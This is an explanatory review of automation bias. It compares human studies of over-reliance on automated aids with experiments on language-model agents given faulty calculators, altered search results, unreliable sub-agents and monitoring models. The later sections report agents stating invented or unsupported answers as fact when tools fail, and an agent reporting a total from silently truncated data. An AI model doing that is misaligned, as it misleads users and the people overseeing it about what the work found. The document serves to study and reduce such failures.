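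Pilots answer for their decisions every day, so asking them to justify a simulated flight may add little. Students don't have that responsibility and have more room to improve. What people are accountable for probably matters too. Clerks have a reason to check payments if they must explain every wrong one, but if they must explain every late one instead, they have a reason to skip the checks. The sub-postmasters were accountable for every pound of a shortfall, but they could not correct Horizon's figures by being more careful.

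Holding people accountable, like ordering them to verify, can only make them look for evidence. It works when the evidence is available, as the gauges were for Skitka's students. The calculator experiments applied a related pressure by offering $5 gift cards for good performance, but this did not make students more suspicious.

### Practising with faults and answering first

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people check an automated aid more after experiencing its failures than after only being warned about them. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting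 a diagnosis, which is a better measure than asking people what they checked.

Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but many checks were still incomplete. Participants who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it gives better evidence about checking than about how many wrong decisions the training would prevent.

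This seems to conflict with LaCour and colleagues' finding that students who became suspicious of one answer kept using the calculator as before. But people in a training session expect to learn how a tool behaves. The students never found out whether the calculator or their own typing was to blame, and if they blamed themselves, they had no reason to change their habits. Practice with faults takes training time and could teach people to expect too many failures, particularly if the aid fails far more often in training than at work.

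Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice at once. Of the other two, one made people wait for the advice and the other made them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with these designs than when each suggestion was shown with an explanation. This result pools the three designs, so it does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

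Writing down an answer before seeing the tool's should help people catch errors, because they will notice a conflict they might otherwise miss. People who are only waiting for the tool's answer may not think about the problem at all. In LaCour and colleagues' study, a four-second delay gave students time to form an estimate, but they weren't asked for one, and the delay had no detectable effect. The junior doctors who read 100 ECGs answered before they saw any suggestion, but because all of them did, we can't tell from that study how much the order contributed to their improvement.

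Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so these designs may do least for the people most inclined to accept a machine's output. The designs also add time to every decision, including the large majority in which the machine is right.

Working out an answer before looking at the display also produces disagreements caused by the person's own mistakes. With the illustrative error rates used earlier for a calculator and mental arithmetic, about 98% of disagreements came from a slip by the user. A disagreement is therefore a better reason to run another check, such as multiplying back, than to replace the displayed answer with one's own.

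Writing down a range instead of an exact answer avoids most of these false alarms and usually takes less work. A student who has written "between 500 and 600" for the cost of a credit hour will accept 563.83 but question an answer of 648.

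## Human countermeasures tried on agents

Researchers have tried several of these remedies on agents, including warnings, instructions to verify results, compulsory reviews, practice with faults and a second checker. Some are easier to enforce on an agent than on a person, because the software running an agent can block its answer until the agent completes a further step. But a remedy that makes an agent doubt its tools can also make it distrust correct results.

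### Warnings and checklists

Sun and colleagues tried three kinds of warning with their broken calculator in 2024. The first was a disclaimer that said the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output. The second added a confidence score between 0 and 1. The third was a checklist based on what people look for, with questions about the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits. The table shows how often models reasoning step by step gave the right answer when the calculator's result was wrong.

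| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

These models are long out of date, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores. The disclaimer raised the average from 63% to 78%, and the two more elaborate warnings did no better. The confidence score should have had an advantage, because the researchers calculated it from how closely the wrong result matched the right one. A real calculator couldn't supply such a score, because it would need the correct answer to compute it.

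Ordering Skitka's students to verify had no detectable effect, but explaining the likely errors to them did. For the models, a bare disclaimer worked about as well as a list of things to check. The results may differ because all of Skitka's students already knew the panel could be wrong, while nothing in the models' original prompt suggested that the calculator might be.

In one test, the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. When they answered without step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised every model's score by 2 to 7 percentage points, but the checklist lowered the scores of three of the five, including Command-R+'s from 83% to 77%. The smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, went from accepting too many wrong results to rejecting too many correct ones. The checklist's last question may have contributed, because a model can only tell whether all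 the digits are correct by redoing the calculation, and it may make a mistake in doing so.

Sun and colleagues also used a checklist of common failures, such as an object being out of reach, for the simulated household robot, where models judged whether a planned action would succeed. Gemini 1.5's F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 49 to 63, but GPT-4o's rose only from 43 to 44. When the models reasoned step by step, the checklist added no more than 3 points for either.

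### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three longer instructions on six of their models. The first, "compare", was to compare what the tool returned with the model's own knowledge and the task's constraints. The second, "verify", was to use the tool again if the two conflicted. The third, "disclose", was to report any conflict and explain the basis for the answer. The table gives the average adoption rate when the tool was faulty and the average accuracy when it worked.

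| Instruction | Code executor: adoption | Code executor: accuracy | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 31.2% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 30.4% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 38.6% | 99.9% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% |

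With the code executor, the instructions to compare and to verify each reduced acceptance of wrong results by nearly a quarter without reducing accuracy. But the agents still accepted almost a third of the wrong results, and the effects varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 48.8% to 23.7% with the instruction to compare, but only to 41.3% with the instruction to verify. GPT-5.4-nano's rate fell from 60.4% to 53.3% with the instruction to compare and to 31.3% with the instruction to verify. Neither instruction helped Muse Glimmer-30B, which already accepted few errors, or Gemma-4-31B, which had accepted about 20%. A developer would therefore have to test the wording on each model.

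The effect of the instruction to verify also depended on the type of calculation. It cut acceptance of wrong sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but acceptance of wrong logarithms only from 66.6% to 58.7%. Like people, agents seem to benefit most from being asked to check when checking is easy.

In search, the instruction to compare seems to lower accuracy by about 3 points, but almost all of the drop comes from one model. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models changed by 0.1 points. Qwen3-30B may have searched less. In the runs with altered results, it received the planted answer for 204 of the 418 questions when told to compare and 381 when told to verify. Its accuracy may therefore have fallen because it often answered from memory, rather than because it rejected what the search tool returned.

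The loss of accuracy with sub-agents was more widespread and occurred mainly on summaries of novels. For these summaries, the instruction to compare reduced adoption of false claims from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy when the reports were correct also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%. The models had presumably read about these nineteenth-century novels in training, and some of what they remembered was wrong or incomplete.

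The search figures also slightly overstate the benefit, because the instructions changed how often agents came across a planted answer. On questions where agents came across one both with and without the instruction, telling them to compare reduced adoption of the planted answer by 5.3 points instead of 7.8, and telling them to verify reduced it by 4.0 points instead of 5.4.

Agents were instructed to verify a search result by making one follow-up query, with different wording or a different date, to find another source. They were told not to repeat the first query. This is good advice for ordinary searches, where a second source may well be right. Here the second query also returned altered results, so the instruction's small effect is not surprising.

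The adoption rate is a poor measure of how well the instruction to disclose worked, because an answer that repeats a wrong value counts as adoption even if it includes a warning. The instruction could therefore have left users better informed without changing the adoption rate.

### Reliability labels

In another test, Yang and colleagues labelled the search results and told the six models to consider the labels. The models accepted 70.3% of the planted answers when every result was labelled "low" reliability, compared with 74.9% when every result was labelled "high" and 75.4% with no label. A score of 0.10 reduced acceptance only to 71.5%. Labels that attributed the results to Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X all gave rates between 71% and 73%, so it made little difference whether the named source was a news agency or a social network.

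Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect. This is much like the result for the word "Verify" on Skitka's panel, which was also the same for every item. If an agent doesn't know the answer and all five search results have low reliability, reporting what they agree on may still be sensible, preferably with a warning. Labels could be more useful if they varied within a set of results, so an agent could prefer the better source. Yang and colleagues labeled only altered results, so the experiment did not measure whether a "low" label would make agents reject correct ones.

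### Retraining with examples of faults

People who saw an automated aid fail during training checked it more afterwards than people who had only heard that it could fail. Yang and colleagues used several standard methods to try to teach three models a similar lesson about search results.

One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example runs. The examples were 194 successful runs with correct search results and 64 runs in which a model resisted a wrong result. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B accepted wrong answers 9.7 points more often, and its accuracy with correct results fell 8.9 points. Qwen3-30B accepted wrong answers 4.5 points less often, and its accuracy fell 2.2 points. All the examples came from Qwen3-30B, which may be why it was the only one of the three models to accept fewer wrong answers.

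Preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same wrong result and rewards the one that does not adopt it, did somewhat better. It lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points with little loss of accuracy, although only the drop for Qwen3-30B was clearly more than chance. Reinforcement learning is perhaps the closest to practising with a faulty aid, because the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the correct ones. It did not clearly change any model's adoption rate.

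The training sets were small, with only 327 pairs of responses for the preference training, so a developer with far more data might get better results. Search also makes this lesson hard to learn, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't check a plausible result. A model might learn more from practising with a faulty calculator, because it can often work out the right answer itself.

Yang and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's internal activations as it read the code executor's results, a remedy with no human counterpart. On 100 problems, a small adjustment to Qwen3-30B reduced adoption of wrong results from 58% to 45% and raised the share of correct answers from 23% to 29%, with no loss of accuracy when the executor worked. The largest adjustment reduced adoption to 3%, but this was because the model had almost stopped giving usable answers. It answered only 2% of the problems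 correctly with the faulty executor and 10% with the working one.

### Required and optional checking

All the instructions so far let the agent decide whether to check. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared optional checks with one the agent could not avoid. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used mathematical tools to solve 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory. The researchers altered at most one tool result per run.

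When reflection was required, the software intercepted the agent's first answer and prompted it to check its reasoning, its use of tools and the answer itself. The agent then had to submit an answer again. In the two optional conditions, the agent could call a checker before answering. In one, the checker was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result. In the other, the checker tested the result by a different operation, such as by substituting a solution back into its equation.

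| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 21 of 29 correct (72.4%) | 22 of 27 correct (81.5%) |
| Required reflection | 28 of 28 correct (100%) | 27 of 27 correct (100%) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 correct (79.3%) | 20 of 25 correct (80.0%) |
| Optional check by another method | 23 of 29 correct (79.3%) | 22 of 26 correct (84.6%) |

The optional checkers helped little because the agents seldom called them. Agents called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the other checker in 19 of 55, and they got the right answer in 25 of those 26 runs. The checkers may be slightly less effective than this suggests, since agents may have called them mainly when an error was already easy to spot.

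In one problem, Sonnet 5 had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The tool incorrectly returned 0. When the fresh reviewer was available, Sonnet 5 correctly calculated the total as 7,240, but wrote that the remainder was 0 and submitted that answer without calling the reviewer. When reflection was required, it also submitted 0 at first. After the reflection prompt, it noticed that 19 × 381 is 7,239, which leaves a remainder of 1, and corrected its answer.

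Some of the agents' checks resembled the plausibility checks people use. When the tool returned only the solution 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0, Haiku 4.5 wrote that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions. It then factored the expression and found the other solution, 3.

Requiring a check from the agents helped much more than telling Skitka's students to verify the panel's instructions. The students could ignore the order, but the agents had to make a second pass before they could finish. In this respect, the agents are more like people who must give their own answer before seeing a machine's.

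When reflection was required, each model wrongly flagged a correct tool return in 1 of 31 runs (3.2%), but neither lost accuracy as a result. With so few runs, the true rate for either model could be as high as about 17%. Required reflection also adds a step to every task, even when the tool is right.

The perfect scores come from a small and easy test. Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to right on eight problems and from right to wrong on none, which is unlikely to be chance. Sonnet 5 had only five such changes, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi point out that both models could have solved most of these problems without the tool. A second look is less likely to help with a calculation that the model cannot do unaided. It might also help less with models like the two Qwen reasoning models, which often wrote down the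 correct value but still gave the tool's value as their answer.

### Repeating the same call

Required reflection also benefited from the fault affecting only one call. In 11 of the 55 runs with reflection, the agent responded to a wrong return by repeating the same call, and got the correct value. Had the fault persisted, those 11 agents would have seen the same wrong number twice. If all 11 had accepted it and nothing else had changed, the share of correct answers would have fallen from 100% to 80%, barely above the 77% that the two models averaged without any checking step. That is a worst case, since some of the agents had already worked out the correct value before they repeated the call.

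Repetition cannot expose a persistent fault because a faulty tool and a working one both give the same result twice. Suppose that an odd-looking result leaves an agent 50% sure that the tool is at fault. If faults of this kind always recur, a second identical result is equally likely either way, and the probability stays at 50%. If nine in ten faults disappear on repetition, the same observation is quite informative:

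(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The probability of a fault then falls to about 9%. An agent that assumes any fault is transient will wrongly draw this conclusion when the fault is persistent, and will be more confident in the wrong number than before it checked.

Running a different calculation on the same faulty tool can reveal an error that repeating the original calculation would miss. Suppose that Yang and colleagues' code executor multiplies every number it prints by 1.5. For 465 × 87, it prints 60,682.5 instead of 40,455 every time the agent runs the program. The agent could check this by dividing 60,682.5 by 87. The result should be 465 if the product was right, but the executor prints 1,046.25. The agent could also write a program that prints only whether the product is above 45,000. Because the executor changes only numbers, it would print "False", which contradicts the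 60,682.5 it printed earlier.

Whether these tricks catch a fault depends on how the fault works. The rigged calculator that reversed every sign during one problem would have passed the division check. The safest check uses a separate tool or the agent's own knowledge. Loran-C could have been that separate tool for the officers of the Royal Majesty.

### A second model as checker

A second person watching the same panel did not help Skitka's students. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents a more capable supervisor. Four models carried out 30 tasks with files, databases and other tools while the researchers introduced nine kinds of fault. Once an error appeared, a monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the agent's work and could instruct it to change course.

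Ordinary software then checked the final answer before the agent could finish. It tested whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple totals and averages from the data the agent had retrieved. The monitoring model judged only whether the answer addressed the original question. If the answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

Seven of the nine faults produced a visible error, such as a refusal to open a file or a locked database, so the experiment is a weaker test of silent faults than its size suggests. In the 2,100 runs with a planned fault and no monitor, agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. With the monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and wrong or unsupported ones fell to 10.8%.

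The silent fault with the worst results was truncated data, where a tool returned only part of the records without any warning. In one case, an agent added up half of the rows in a file and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. Runs with this fault ended in a false answer 38.3% of the time without the monitor and 32.1% of the time with it. The monitor did not act in 224 of these 324 runs because no error appeared.

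The final check could not catch the problem either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, and recalculating from those rows gives the same total. The Royal Majesty's officers made the same kind of check when they plotted the GPS position on a paper chart. The agent could have discovered the missing rows by counting the lines in the file with another tool, since each fault affected only a particular tool or request.

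The monitor also had drawbacks. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of false answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The other three models gave more correct answers than before. Monitoring also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps.

In an earlier version, Kaynar and colleagues asked the monitoring model directly whether an answer was made up. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The researchers moved most of the decision into software because the model had no independent evidence for checking the answers.

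A simpler measure in the same study, an instruction to report missing data honestly and never invent a value, reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct ones. It didn't reduce false answers when data was silently truncated; their rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows treats its total as complete and doesn't report a gap.

Writing out their reasoning before acting did help agents when data was truncated. When Kaynar and colleagues had them skip this step, false answers rose from 38% to 52% for truncated data and from 17.3% to 25.6% overall. The agents seem to have used the reasoning partly to notice that a result looked incomplete.

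### When agents ignore a correct result

Agents can also trust their tools too little. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models trained to solve mathematical problems by combining their own reasoning with code. In one problem, the code correctly gave 17 for the square of the shortest distance from a point to a curve, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. Four such models were tested on four problem sets, and in every combination at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result from the code.

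These figures are compatible with the high adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues studied wrong answers from models with a working tool, and a model given a correct result can only go wrong by ignoring or misusing it. Their models were also trained differently. Both errors matter when developers choose a remedy, because a warning that helps an agent that relies on its tools too much would harm one that relies on them too little.

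The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. As a model writes each piece of code, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the short chunks of text it works with. The method takes the highest probability at each of the *n* steps and combines them as a geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/*n*)

A single low probability pulls this mean down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, three tokens at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 give a C of about 0.88. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence in which the model expresses great confidence in the code and resolves to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one that prompts the model to reconsider the code or its reasoning.

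This raised eight models' average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. ReTool-32B gained the most, going from 61.7% to 69.2%. The models also tended to finish sooner because they spent less time disputing correct results.

The method addresses mistakes in the code and assumes that the tool runs the code properly. Xu and colleagues did not test it with altered results, and it could easily make a silent fault worse. Most of the programs in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test needed only one operation, so a model would probably write them with high confidence. The method would then lead it to accept whatever the faulty executor returned. Being confident in the code is different from having reason to trust the tool that runs it, just as a student can be certain of having typed 1994 − 1942 correctly and still get a wrong answer from a rigged calculator.

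### Estimates, casting out nines and known answers

None of these experiments required agents to write down an estimate before calling a tool. Sun and colleagues suggested a similar procedure for later work, in which a model first produces its own answer and then compares it with the tool's in a separate step. The instruction to compare is related, but an agent follows it only after the wrong result is already in its context.

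Some evidence suggests that an earlier estimate would help. Yang and colleagues' models rejected nearly all wrong numbers that came from a user when they had no code executor and probably did the calculation themselves. However, checking the tool against an exact answer from the model would cause many false alarms, because the models got 15% of the arithmetic problems wrong without a tool. A code executor that fails once in 1,000 runs would be at fault in fewer than 1% of disagreements, by the same reasoning as for a calculator and its user.

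As with people, an estimated range would be more useful than an exact estimate. The software could record the agent's range before the agent calls the tool, and require a different check if the result falls outside it. That would also prevent the agent from reporting the tool's number after detecting a conflict, as the Qwen models often did. Researchers would need to measure how often the ranges exclude a correct result.

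Casting out nines is probably less valuable to agents than to people. It takes less work than repeating a long calculation by hand, but software can repeat the calculation on a second executor almost instantly and catch errors that casting out nines misses. The method might still help an agent that has no other tool. The agent would have to add the digits itself, because a faulty executor could also get the check wrong, and a slip could make it distrust a correct result. In Sun and colleagues' study, models often rejected correct results because they had miscopied a number, which suggests that such slips could be common in weak models.

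A call with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, seems more promising for persistent faults. It would always expose the fault in Yang and colleagues' executor, which changed every number by at least 1%. An agent that saw −6 instead of 4 could work out that the executor was multiplying by −1.5, and divide later results by the same factor. The test takes one short call and should almost never cause a false alarm, since the agent is certain of the answer.

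Testing the tool on a problem with a known answer would not have caught every fault in these experiments. The students' calculator gave wrong answers only on certain problems, so it would have answered 2 + 2 correctly and then got the birthday subtraction wrong. A fault that affects a single call could affect the test but not the real calculation, or the reverse. To catch a database that drops one filter, the test query would have to use that filter, for example to count a small group of samples that someone has already checked by hand.
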